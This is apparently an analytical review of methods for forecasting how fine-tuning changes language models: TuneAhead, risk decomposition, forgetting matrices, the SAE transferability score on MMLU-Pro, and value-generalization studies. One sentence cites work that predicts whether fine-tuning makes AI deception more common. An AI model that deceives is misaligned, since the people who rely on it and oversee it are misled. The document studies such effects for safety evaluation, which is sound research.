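The savings also leave out the compute used for the past runs. Luo, Long and colleagues estimate about 30 GPU-hours for ten full runs, so 1,300 runs would take about 3,900 GPU-hours with one seed each, and they used three. At the 55% threshold, screening saves about 1.75 GPU-hours per candidate. Even with one seed, a developer with no past runs would have to screen more than 2,200 candidates to save as much compute as those runs used. The method is most useful to someone who already has results from many runs on the same model.

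### What an average says about single domains

An accurate forecast of average MMLU accuracy can still miss large changes in single subjects, since gains and losses cancel out in an average.

The appendix to *TuneAhead* partly addresses this by sorting the 57 subjects into seven groups. The error ranges from 1.41 points for general knowledge to 1.62 for science and mathematics, with 1.48 for health and 1.53 for the humanities, which include law. Within each group, forecasts and true scores correlate at 0.98 or higher.

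These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that TuneAhead can predict which domain will suffer most. Suppose one run leaves a model at 30% in law and 34% in medicine, and another leaves it at 70% and 66%. A forecast of 32% for both subjects in the first run and 68% for both in the second is off by only 2 points each time and ranks the runs correctly in each subject, but it doesn't predict which subject will score lower in either run. Because broken models tend to do badly everywhere, a forecast of overall damage could do well in all seven groups. A stricter test would subtract each run's average from its domain scores and measure how well the method predicts the remaining differences.

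The groups are also broad. In a group of 15 subjects, a 10-point fall in one subject lowers the average by only 0.7 points, less than half the typical error. The 9.8-point loss in engineering from the mathematics run described at the start could go unnoticed in a group like that.

### Which uncertainty a trial run can remove

Some of the remaining error comes from the predictor, and some would remain with a perfect one. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, separate the sources of uncertainty about a run's final score, $R$. Let $V_s$ be the average variance of $R$ that remains for an ideal forecaster who knows the model, dataset and settings. Let $V_c$ be what remains after the forecaster also watches $c$ training steps, and $V_\infty$ what remains after watching the whole run. The total uncertainty then splits into four parts:

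$$\text{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(R)-V_s}_{\text{descriptions remove}} + \underbrace{V_s-V_c}_{\text{trial run removes}} + \underbrace{V_c-V_\infty}_{\text{longer run would remove}} + \underbrace{V_\infty}_{\text{neither removes}}.$$

A description can show that a dataset is full of duplicates, but not that an unlucky order of examples will make training unstable. A trial run may show that instability as it develops. Neither can remove randomness from the final test, such as variation in the sampled answers.

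TuneAhead's errors give a rough idea of how much dataset features and a trial run each improve a forecast. The test scores had a variance of about 289. Forecasts from dataset features alone left a squared error of 12.3, and adding the trial run reduced it to 2.2. The dataset features therefore removed about 277, and the trial run about 10 more. This estimate is crude because the predictors weren't ideal and because the trial-run features alone would have left only 11.4. Most of the 277 is probably the difference between broken and working models, which either set of features can detect.

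Luo, Wang and Tang argue that the part a longer run would remove can't shrink arbitrarily fast, because each new batch adds noise. They model it as $V_c - V_\infty \approx Kc^{-\alpha}$, where $K$ sets its size and $\alpha$ its speed. With $\alpha = 1$, doubling the trial run halves this uncertainty, whereas with $\alpha = 0.5$ it leaves 71%. If each step costs as much as $q$ units of squared error, the best length is

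$$c^* = \left(\frac{\alpha K}{q}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

With $K = 100$ and $q = 0.01$, the best trial run has 100 steps when $\alpha = 1$ and about 290 when $\alpha = 0.5$, so trials should be longer for tasks whose outcomes become clear more slowly.

The paper sorts tasks into three groups on this basis. For sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), descriptions are nearly enough for a forecast. For grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), performance looks flat for long stretches early in training, so short trials mislead. In the third group, noise dominates and longer trials hardly help. Luo, Wang and Tang place tasks with many wrong labels there, but that doesn't follow from their definition. Someone who has watched the whole run knows the final weights, which already reflect any effect of the wrong labels, so the only remaining uncertainty is the randomness of the test.

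To test the theory, researchers trained five models on several tasks, with 1,500 repeated runs for each task and trial length, and measured how much the results varied between runs. They also adjusted the curves so that this variation could never rise with trial length, which builds in part of the predicted decline. Trial runs of 25 steps put 69% of tasks in the same group as the full analysis, and runs of 100 steps matched it for 90%. Runs of 200 steps cost 71% more than runs of 100 and didn't improve the agreement.

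The framework applies to any score, so $R$ could be a law score after training on mathematics. But the groups describe a task together with its score, so a trial long enough to forecast sentiment accuracy may be too short to forecast how the same training affects law scores.

### Completing a table of past forgetting

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, predicted which individual texts a model would forget. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-7B, an open model with public pretraining data, on each of 85 tasks. They then measured how much the loss rose on each of 141,876 passages from that data. The results form a matrix with a row for each task and a column for each passage.

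Such a matrix is predictable if a few patterns explain most of it. In the simplest pattern, each entry is a number for how destructive the task is times a number for how fragile the passage is. A matrix with one such pattern has rank 1, and a sum of two has rank 2. The invented matrix below has rank 2, and the entries to predict are in bold.

| Training task | Web page | Book | Code post 1 | Code post 2 |
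|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| New task | 3 | **6** | 2 | **5** |

In a matrix of rank 2, the new row must be a multiple of row A plus a multiple of row B. Only $5A - B$ gives the known values, since $5 \times 1 - 2 = 3$ for the web page and $5 \times 1 - 3 = 2$ for the first code post. The missing values are then $5 \times 2 - 4 = 6$ and $5 \times 2 - 5 = 5$. With rank 1, fitting row A to the web page alone would give three times row A, which forecasts 3 for the first code post instead of 2. Film recommendation services fill in missing ratings in much the same way.

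Real matrices contain noise, so Jin and Ren measured 30 passages for each new task and used five products. Three products explained more than 69% of the variation for OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Some patterns corresponded to a recognisable subject. For example, OLMo-7B's performance on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow fell less when it learned summarisation and more when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks.

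The table below compares the errors of matrix completion with those of two alternatives. An additive baseline assigns one number to each task and one to each passage, then predicts the result for a pair by adding the two. A text-based method learns from the content of the tasks and passages. Errors are comparable only within a row.

| Model and new tasks | Additive | Matrix completion | Text-based |
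|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, familiar types | 7.40 | 7.14 | 7.44 |
| OLMo-7B, new types | 5.83 | 5.76 | 6.16 |
| MPT-7B, familiar types | 13.33 | 10.41 | 13.86 |
| MPT-7B, new types | 10.02 | 7.03 | 10.59 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct, familiar types | 15.57 | 13.74 | 13.94 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct, new types | 38.90 | 40.47 | 41.22 |

Matrix completion helped a lot for MPT-7B but outperformed simple addition by only 1% to 4% for OLMo-7B. For the instruction-tuned model, it did worse than addition on new types of task. Much of the predictable damage therefore seems to come from some tasks being more harmful and some passages more fragile, regardless of how they are paired.

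On OLMo-1B, the similarity between a task and a passage barely predicted forgetting. No measure of similarity had a correlation with forgetting above 0.1, whether it compared words, representations or gradients. The product of gradients, which predicts the effect of a single small step, had a correlation of only 0.06 over a whole run. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026), which cites Jin and Ren, examines when such one-step approximations can bound forgetting.

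Jin and Ren tested models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 13 billion parameters, and the newer ones already looked harder to predict. Three products explained more than 88% of the variation for Pythia and MPT, about 75% for OLMo-7B and about 65% for OLMo 2. Severe damage was again easier to predict. When they raised OLMo-7B's learning rate from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$, it forgot much more, and the share explained rose from 75% to 96%. But the share was also high (93%) with LoRA training, which caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, so severity isn't the whole explanation.

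The main version of the method requires fine-tuning the model on the new task before measuring the 30 passages, so it isn't strictly a forecast, but it avoids testing all the others. A second version measures the passages after 10% of the training steps, which makes it a kind of trial run.

Jin and Ren used the predictions to choose old passages to mix into fine-tuning. In most settings, this reduced the loss on other old text significantly more than mixing in random passages did. It helped much less with benchmark scores. When they fine-tuned OLMo-7B-Instruct on four new tasks, its average instruction-following score on IFEval fell from 39.9% to 21.0% without old passages, and to 21.1% with the chosen ones.

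## Forecasting from internal features: the sparse autoencoder transferability score

Forecasts built on past runs require a record of those runs, and a forecast of average performance can miss a sharp drop in a single subject. Zhang and colleagues designed the SAE-based transferability score (STS) to rank subjects by how much a planned run will change the model's performance on them, without training anything. Computing the score requires the original model, a sparse autoencoder for that model, a few worked answers from the training data and a sample of questions from each subject. One of its tests used the mathematics run described at the start.

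### How the score works

The method uses in-context learning as a preview of fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues assume that training on a set of worked answers will change many of the same features as placing a few of them in the prompt. Subjects that rely on those features should then change most. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the model on training problems, once on their own and once with two worked answers from the training data placed before them.
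2. For each SAE feature, average the squared difference between the two runs, and keep the 100 features with the largest averages.
3. In each target subject, measure either how active those 100 features are or how strongly they respond to worked examples from that subject.

Let $h_j(x)$ be the activation of feature $j$ on a text $x$, and $h_j(c,x)$ its activation when the worked examples $c$ come first. The set of chosen features is

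$$D = \text{Top}_{100}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{train}}\big[(h_j(c_{\text{train}},x)-h_j(x))^2\big].$$

The two versions of the score for a subject $T$ are

$$\text{STS}_{\text{act}}(T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in T}\sum_{j\in D}h_j(x), \qquad \text{STS}_{\text{ICL}}(T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in T}\sum_{j\in D}\big(h_j(c_T,x)-h_j(x)\big)^2 .$$

Zhang and colleagues sampled activations from 20,000 tokens to choose the features and from 10,000 tokens in each subject. For $\text{STS}_{\text{ICL}}$ they used five worked examples per subject.

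Suppose an autoencoder has only four features, and the method keeps two of them. Each cell below gives a feature's average activation without worked examples, then with them:

| Feature | Training problems | Squared change | Engineering | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra steps | 2 → 5 | 9 | 3 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
| Units of measurement | 1 → 3 | 4 | 4 → 6 | 1 → 1.5 |
| Legal terms | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 7 |
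| Greetings | 1 → 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The method keeps the features for algebra steps and units. It excludes the legal feature, which responds strongly to legal examples, because the mathematics examples left it unchanged. $\text{STS}_{\text{act}}$ is $3+4=7$ for engineering and $0+1=1$ for law. $\text{STS}_{\text{ICL}}$ is $1^2+2^2=5$ for engineering and $0^2+0.5^2=0.25$ for law. Both versions forecast a larger change in engineering than in law.

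Neither version of the score gives the change in points. To turn a score of 5 into an expected loss, a developer would have to fit a line to results from earlier runs. The formulas also leave out the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, which can determine whether a run causes severe forgetting or almost none. The score can therefore rank subjects within a run, but it can't show whether the run is safe.

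### Do prompts reveal what training will change?

The score depends on two premises: that fine-tuning concentrates its changes in a small number of features, and that worked examples reveal which ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that the 100 SAE features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change, although they made up less than 1% of the features in any autoencoder used. Changes in the raw activations were spread more evenly. The change in SAE features was therefore concentrated, but three quarters of it was outside the top 100.

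*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports a similar contrast between raw activations and SAE features. After Gemma 3 1B was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its raw activations at a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, while the similarity of the SAE features had fallen to 0.557. Some of that gap may come from the autoencoder's threshold, since a tiny change in an activation can switch a feature on or off. The study also found that training on very different tasks disturbed features unrelated to any of them. Disturbing these features could reduce performance on other tasks, and a list of features drawn from mathematics prompts would probably miss them.

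To test the second premise, Zhang and colleagues compared the 100 features they had predicted would change most in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning with the 100 that did. They got 62 right for a programming dataset and 57 for a dataset of conversations about men's mental health. Two sets of 100 features chosen at random from the 28,672 would have about 0.35 features in common on average.

Random sets are a weak control, however, because some features vary a lot on almost any text and could appear on both lists whatever the training data contained. Choosing 100 features with worked answers from an unrelated subject would be a stricter control. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by having a language model label features as mathematics, code or general dialogue, then checking which ones appeared among the top 500 guesses for the mathematics dataset. The list contained 63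 of 100 mathematics features but only 7 of 100 code features, so the guesses depend on the training subject. But the labels describe features chosen with mathematics prompts, and they don't establish that fine-tuning changes the same ones.

A training experiment by Zhang and colleagues adds some support. They froze the model and trained only five small added layers, each connected to 3,000 chosen features. Mathematics accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.9% with the guessed features and fell to 74.0% with random ones. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.3%, so the guessed features recovered about a third of its gain.

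*IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) found less agreement between prompting and training. The study gave Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters a few worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuned copies on the same examples, and compared the activations from their attention layers. These were poorly aligned, especially in the middle layers. Training a model to imitate its own prompted activations before ordinary SFT also helped a great deal. With four training examples, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 90.4% on film-review sentiment, compared with 65.2% after SFT alone. If SFT already produced the same internal changes as prompting, the extra step should have made little difference.

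The two findings can both be true. Mishra and colleagues compared the full direction of the activations at each token, while STS needs only a list of the features that change most on average. Two processes could alter the same features in different or even opposite directions. A 57% match is therefore compatible with poor alignment, and it does not show that prompting and training affect the model's answers in the same way.

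### The mathematics runs

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. They measured the changes on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. The table gives the changes in points, leaving out a miscellaneous category called "other":

| Subject | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
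|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | −11.97 | −9.80 | −9.29 |
| Physics | −5.70 | −5.24 | −0.54 |
| Chemistry | −5.39 | −6.36 | −0.62 |
| Law | −3.72 | −0.19 | −1.73 |
| Philosophy | −2.61 | −2.40 | 0.00 |
| Health | −1.10 | −2.93 | −1.47 |
| Computer science | −0.97 | −4.88 | −3.66 |
| Economics | −0.95 | −2.61 | −0.71 |
| Mathematics | −0.89 | −2.89 | +1.41 |
| Psychology | −0.63 | −0.37 | −0.05 |
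| Biology | −0.42 | +1.53 | −0.56 |
| History | −0.26 | +0.26 | −0.79 |
| Business | −0.12 | −4.43 | −1.27 |

Even mathematics scores fell in two of the three models. Qwen's score rose by 6.6 points on a separate mathematics test but fell by 2.89 points on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions. Answer format could explain part of this difference, since LIMO's long solutions end with a boxed answer and MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice. Format could also affect engineering scores, since many engineering questions need calculation. Rescoring the saved outputs would show how much of the loss is due to format.

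*MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, classifies mathematics, physics and engineering as focused on reasoning, and history, law and psychology as heavy on knowledge. Llama lost an average of 6.2 points on the reasoning subjects and 1.5 on the knowledge subjects, Qwen lost 6.0 and 0.1, and Gemma lost 2.8 and 0.9. Scores thus fell more on the subjects closest to the training data. In Gemma, though, this was due to engineering, and the average score on mathematics and physics rose by 0.4 points.

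Many of the smaller changes could be noise. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, or roughly 860 per subject. If a fifth of a model's answers change from right to wrong or wrong to right, chance alone typically moves a subject's score by about 1.5 points. Gemma's gain in mathematics and Llama's loss are smaller than that. The order of the subjects near the bottom of the Llama column means very little.

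The runs were also short, at 32 to 40 weight updates (ten passes through 817 examples in batches of 256), fewer than the 100 steps in one of TuneAhead's trial runs. A developer could have trained these models and tested them directly. The score could save more compute on longer runs if an autoencoder for the model already exists.

### Correlations from a few chosen subjects

Zhang and colleagues report these Pearson correlations between the score and the size of the change:

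| Model | Training data | $\text{STS}_{\text{act}}$ | $\text{STS}_{\text{ICL}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | mathematics | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | mathematics | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | mathematics | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | programming | | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | mental health | | 0.71 |

The prompt-based version is more consistent across models. The conference abstract reports correlations "above 0.75", which is true of this version on the three mathematics runs but not on the mental-health data. A later figure of 0.7 covers all five runs.

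These correlations come from only some of the 14 subjects. For the mathematics runs, Zhang and colleagues selected "four MMLU-Pro domains with the largest and smallest performance shifts", which could mean four subjects in total or four at each end. For a correlation of 0.78, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.72 to nearly 1 with four subjects, and from 0.17 to 0.96 with eight. Repeating the experiment three times changed the correlations by only 0.01 to 0.03, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence of statistical significance. But the repeats show only that the result is stable for the chosen subjects, and don't reduce the uncertainty from having so few.

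Choosing the extremes also inflates a correlation, as this invented example with eight subjects shows:

| Subject | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast score | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Actual loss, points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Across all eight subjects the correlation is 0.57, so the score explains about a third of the variation in losses. Keeping only the subjects with the two smallest and two largest losses (A, B, G and H) raises the correlation to 0.85 and the share of variation explained to nearly three quarters. The increase comes from removing subjects C to F, where the score predicted losses poorly, rather than from better forecasts.

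If the scores had no relation to the losses, selecting the extremes would not create a correlation, on average. STS therefore probably carries some information about which subjects will change, but the published correlations likely overstate how well it ranks all of them. A developer can't make the same selection, because nobody knows before the run which subjects will be the extremes.

Engineering raises a separate problem because it lost far more than most other subjects in every model, and Pearson correlations give such outliers a lot of weight. A forecast that gave engineering a score of 1 and each of the other 12 subjects in the domain table a score of 0 would have a correlation with the size of the change of 0.83 for Llama, 0.70 for Qwen and 0.92 for Gemma. That forecast uses hindsight, so it isn't a fair competitor, but it shows that a high correlation can come from getting a single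 subject right. Engineering fell most in all three models, so someone with results from one model could have picked it out in the other two. Reporting the rank correlation over all 14 subjects, with and without engineering, would show how much STS adds.

### Size without direction

Both versions of the score add up quantities that can't be negative, so neither can distinguish a gain from a loss. In the mathematics runs, Qwen improved by 1.53 points in biology, but STS could at best have predicted the size of that change.

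Zhang and colleagues reply that performance fell in almost every subject, so the subjects differed mainly in how much they lost. On this view, knowing the size of a change is enough to decide where to take precautions. The reply is fair for these runs, because 35 of the 39 changes in the domain table are losses and the three gains are all small.

Post-training doesn't always lower performance on other tasks. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, training on film reviews raised accuracy on Flipkart reviews about as much as training on Amazon reviews lowered it. A score that perfectly predicted the size of the change would be nearly the same for both runs. Before relying on STS, a developer would need another reason to expect losses, such as results from earlier runs with similar data. The name is also unhelpful, since a high "transferability" score in the mathematics runs meant that performance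 on a subject was likely to fall.

The overlap between tasks' components, measured in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, has the same limit.

### Which parts of the method matter

Zhang and colleagues compared STS with simpler measures on the Qwen mathematics run. STS had a correlation of 0.79 with the changes, while similarity between the training problems and each subject had a correlation of only 0.11. Similarity between the model's representations before and after training had a correlation of 0.61, but calculating it requires the trained model.

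They also fitted a probe to predict the changes directly from activations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.03 with the actual changes when it used raw activations and 0.08 when it used SAE features. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a forecast has to identify the features that training will shift, and that knowing which features are active in a subject isn't enough. The comparison is weak evidence against activations in general, because a probe with thousands of inputs and at most 14 subjects to fit can easily fit noise. Applying both steps of STS to raw activations would be a fairer test. Zhang and colleagues did try the first step that way, and the overlap between guessed and actual changes was low.

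The correlation was clearly lower with a 16,000-feature autoencoder than with a 131,000-feature one. It stayed consistent whether the features came from layer 15, 20 or 25 of Qwen. Replacing the 100 most shifted features with ones that had shifted less weakened the correlation, as the method's logic predicts.

For Gemma, they also varied how many features were active at once:

| Average active features per token | Correlation with the changes |
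|---|---|
| 13 | 0.78 |
| 22 | 0.77 |
| 37 | 0.72 |
| 63 | 0.75 |
| 109 | 0.65 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the trend to monosemanticity, which means that a feature responds to a single concept. Sparser autoencoders are generally more monosemantic. The explanation is reasonable, but they didn't measure monosemanticity in this experiment, and with so few subjects the differences between 0.72 and 0.78 are too small to interpret. Only the drop at 109 stands out, and even that could depend on one or two subjects.

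### Using the score to choose extra data

To test whether the forecast could lead to a better training run, Zhang and colleagues added 220 examples from engineering and law, in different proportions, to the 817 mathematics problems. They took these examples from one half of MMLU-Pro and tested on the other half. For the answers, they used those the Qwen model had written before fine-tuning.

More engineering data substantially improved the engineering score, while more law data barely changed the law score. The model performed well in both subjects when trained with the 220 examples divided in proportion to their STS values. It also kept most of its gain in mathematics, scoring 80.1%, compared with 81.3% without the extra data and 74.7% before training.

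This shows that a small amount of well-chosen data can repair much of the damage, but it is weaker evidence for the score itself. Zhang and colleagues chose engineering and law because they already knew these subjects had changed most and least. Law had lost only 0.19 points, so extra law data had almost nothing to recover. A better test of the score would apply it to subjects whose results they hadn't seen and compare its data proportions with an even split. The extra examples also closely resembled the test questions and contained the model's own answers, and training on such answers often limits forgetting by itself.

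### Why the forecast fails for reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems. They calculated the score as before, placing correct worked solutions from the dataset in the prompt. This time the score correlated only weakly with the changes on MMLU-Pro.

To find out which step had failed, they replaced the 100 guessed features with the 100 that had changed most during RL, and the correlation became strong. The guessed and actual features also overlapped much less than they had for SFT. So the method seems to fail after RL because it guesses poorly which features will change, while its second step, measuring how much a subject depends on the changed features, still seems to work.

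The difference in training data may explain this. Two worked solutions in the prompt are a sample of what SFT will teach the model, but in RL the model learns from its own answers, which may look nothing like those solutions. The next test could use the original model's own correct answers as the worked examples. Even this might not be enough, because RL can make a model favour answers it rarely gave before.

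RL may also leave fewer changed features for the method to find. Du and colleagues saw substantial changes in only about ten features when they trained a smaller Qwen model with GRPO. If the larger model behaved similarly, most features in a top-100 list would have changed very little. Such small changes are hard to predict and may not matter.

A score that needs the actual changes from training can't help anyone decide whether to start a run. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the score on a finished RL model to estimate which subjects changed without testing them all. That could help when tests are expensive. For a multiple-choice benchmark like MMLU-Pro, running the test directly shows which subjects changed and whether accuracy rose or fell.

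### Features that work in one domain and fail in another

STS chooses features using the training subject and then relies on them in other subjects. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested how well features transfer in this way for one concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used autoencoders with about 131,000 features for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and searched for single features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions about short passages.

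The best features were right about 80% of the time on new questions of the same type, compared with about 90% for a linear probe on the full residual stream. Heindrich and colleagues then applied both to other kinds of question: yes-or-no questions, equations with undefined variables, and questions about people who might or might not be famous. The features' accuracy ranged from almost random to better than the probe's. Several did well on equations but badly on yes-or-no questions. The probe's accuracy also varied widely, and it failed on the questions about people.

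A separate search of each dataset found single features with more than 80% accuracy in every domain, but these were often not the features found with the original passages. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on the original type of question but generally not on the others.

These results are a concern for STS because a feature that tracks algebra steps in competition problems may respond to something else in engineering questions. Summing 100 features partly protects the score, since only their combined activity has to indicate how exposed a subject is, and each feature doesn't need to represent the same concept everywhere. But if the features respond differently across subjects, the scores aren't strictly comparable. Galichin and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also change when a feature activates, which adds a second source of mismatch.

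Transfer can work better for concepts other than answerability. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that SAE features worked better than the model's raw hidden states or simple word counts for classifying text in safety-related tasks. Classifiers using these features also detected toxic text in languages they hadn't been trained on. Toxicity may transfer across domains more easily than answerability, which often depends on background knowledge about the subject.

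As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of STS. A test on all 14 subjects should be fairly easy, because the code released with the paper, PKU-ML's *STS (SAE-based Transferability Score)*, includes a script for extracting features and a notebook for calculating the score and its correlations. A new test would also benefit from a second benchmark, because MMLU Pro could still be used to detect losses in a current model but leaves little room to detect gains. According to Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026), the best model now scores 92.38%, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new releases.

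The closest related evidence comes from steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a feature to its activations. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) forecast these side effects from statistics collected on each feature before steering. The forecasts worked well in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, but only weakly in Gemma 2 2B. The most informative statistics also differed between models and autoencoders, so a developer would have to revalidate such forecasts for each new model.

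## How internal measures and performance forecasts compare on the same outcomes

Published accuracies for forecasts of post-training range from an $R^2$ of 0.99 to a correlation of 0.45, but they aren't directly comparable because each study predicted something different. Luo and colleagues report the 0.99 for TuneAhead, which forecasts a model's average accuracy in a pool of runs that included many broken models. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports the 0.45 for the harder task of forecasting how training a model to follow one value, such as giving honest feedback, changes how well it follows 65 others.

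The units differ too. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, predicted whether fine-tuning would make failures such as deception more common. Their best system has an AUROC of 0.80. Given one case where the failure increased and one where it didn't, the system gives the first a higher probability 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Increases made up 22% of their test cases. At that rate, an AUROC of 0.80 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.44 if the forecasts for increases and for other cases followed bell curves of equal width, so it may be no better than a correlation of 0.45.

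The $R^2$ that counts as a good fit also depends on the range of outcomes. Zhang and colleagues presented an $R^2$ of 0.60 to 0.66 as strong support for the prompt-based version of their transferability score. Shenfeld and colleagues found that changes in activations predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.55, but rejected them as a predictor because another measure reached 0.96 on the same runs.

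The methods also need different things, at different times:

| Measure | What it needs | When it is available | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | original and trained models | during or after the run | overall forgetting |
| Change in weights or activations | original and trained models | during or after the run | overall forgetting |
| SAE transferability score | original model, autoencoder, worked answers, questions from each subject | before the run | which subjects change most, without direction |
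| Persona vectors | original model, examples of following and violating each value | before the run | which values rise or fall |
| Embeddings of example behaviour | the same examples and a text-embedding model | before the run | which values rise or fall |
| Reading the dataset | the data, plus results from other models and datasets | before the run | whether a failure becomes more common |
| Small models' scores | small models trained on the same data | before the large run | the large model's score |
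| TuneAhead | 100 training steps and a record of past runs | early in the run | average accuracy |
| Matrix completion | a table of past forgetting and 30 new measurements | after 10% of the run, or at the end | loss on each old passage |
| Another model's finished run | that run and its test results | before the run | the change in each domain, with direction |

Only comparing internal measures with performance forecasts on the same outcomes can show whether looking inside the model helps with forecasting. A few published results allow at least a partial comparison.

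### Another model's run as the forecast

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the same 817 mathematics problems and published the change in each MMLU-Pro subject. Someone planning the Qwen run could therefore have used Llama's finished run as a forecast. The correlations below are new calculations from those changes. They use the size of each change and ignore its direction, as the transferability score does.

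| Forecast from | Changes in | 13 subjects | Without engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Llama and Gemma, averaged | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | 0.73 | −0.17 |

The calculation leaves out the category "other" because its value for Qwen is missing. The published table lists subjects by size of change, and the missing entry falls between biology (1.53) and psychology (0.37), so its value must be in that range. Any value in the range gives a correlation of 0.74 to 0.76 between Llama and Qwen, or 0.41 to 0.44 if engineering is excluded.

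Zhang and colleagues tested their transferability score only on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes. On Qwen, the two versions of the score reached correlations of 0.78 and 0.90. Selecting subjects the same way raises the correlation between Llama's and Qwen's changes to 0.91 with two subjects at each end, and to about 0.82 with four. Llama's results therefore forecast Qwen's about as well as the features inside Qwen did.

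Neither result provides much evidence about the subjects other than engineering. With 12 subjects, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be distinguishable from zero, and none in the last column does. Law scores fell 3.72 points in Llama and 0.19 in Qwen, while business scores fell 0.12 in Llama and 4.43 in Qwen.

A finished run has the advantage of giving a forecast in points. Using Llama's change in each subject as the forecast for Qwen gives an average error of 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 when Llama's average change is used for every subject. But Llama got worse in all 13 subjects, so neither forecast would have predicted Qwen's small gains in biology and history.

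This forecast also requires a full training run on another model. If the two models are similar in size, that run takes about as much compute as the one being forecast. The forecast makes sense only if the other model is much smaller or someone has already done the run.

### Outputs, weights and activations

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the most measures on the same runs. On ParityMNIST, their small digit-recognition test, they fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting as a function of each measure:

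| Measure | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| **Change in outputs on the new task** | |
| KL from the original model to the trained one | 0.96 |
| KL in the other direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Straight-line (L2) distance | 0.56 |
| **Change in weights** | |
| Weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute changes (L1) | 0.34 |
| **Change in activations** | |
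| Straight-line (L2) distance | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute changes (L1) | 0.52 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The spectral norm of a change in a weight matrix is the largest factor by which that change can stretch an input.

The importance-weighted measure used a Fisher matrix, which estimates how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated this matrix on inputs from the old task, which gave the measure information that the KL divergence, calculated only on the new task, didn't have. The measure still predicted forgetting far less well than the KL divergence did.

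Shenfeld and colleagues also looked at how many weights changed and at the rank of the changes, but neither could explain the differences in forgetting. The changes had full rank under every training method. Earlier work had suggested that RL forgets less because it changes only a small share of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced that small share to bfloat16, a number format with so few digits that it rounds many small updates away. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, performance was identical and the updates were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

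Activation changes tracked forgetting poorly partly because the same shift in activations went with different amounts of forgetting under different training methods. A single curve through all the runs therefore fits badly, even if the measure tracks forgetting well within each method. For someone who always trains the same way, activation changes could be more useful than they appear in the table.

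Output measures predicted forgetting better than internal measures, but this comparison was made only in a three-layer network with a single old task to forget. For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report only the fit for KL.

### Forecasting how values change together

Liu and colleagues tested forecasts that don't require a trained model, and did so on far more outcomes. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as correcting bad advice instead of validating it and avoiding unnecessary padding.

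The experiment used four pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Qwen 3. Each copy was trained to follow a single value, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or direct preference optimisation (DPO). The SFT data consisted of 5,000 generated conversations in which an assistant follows the value. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The DPO data consisted of 4,000 pairs per value, selected from public datasets. Only 49 of the 66 values had enough pairs, so the comparison covers 49 trained values and 66 tested ones.

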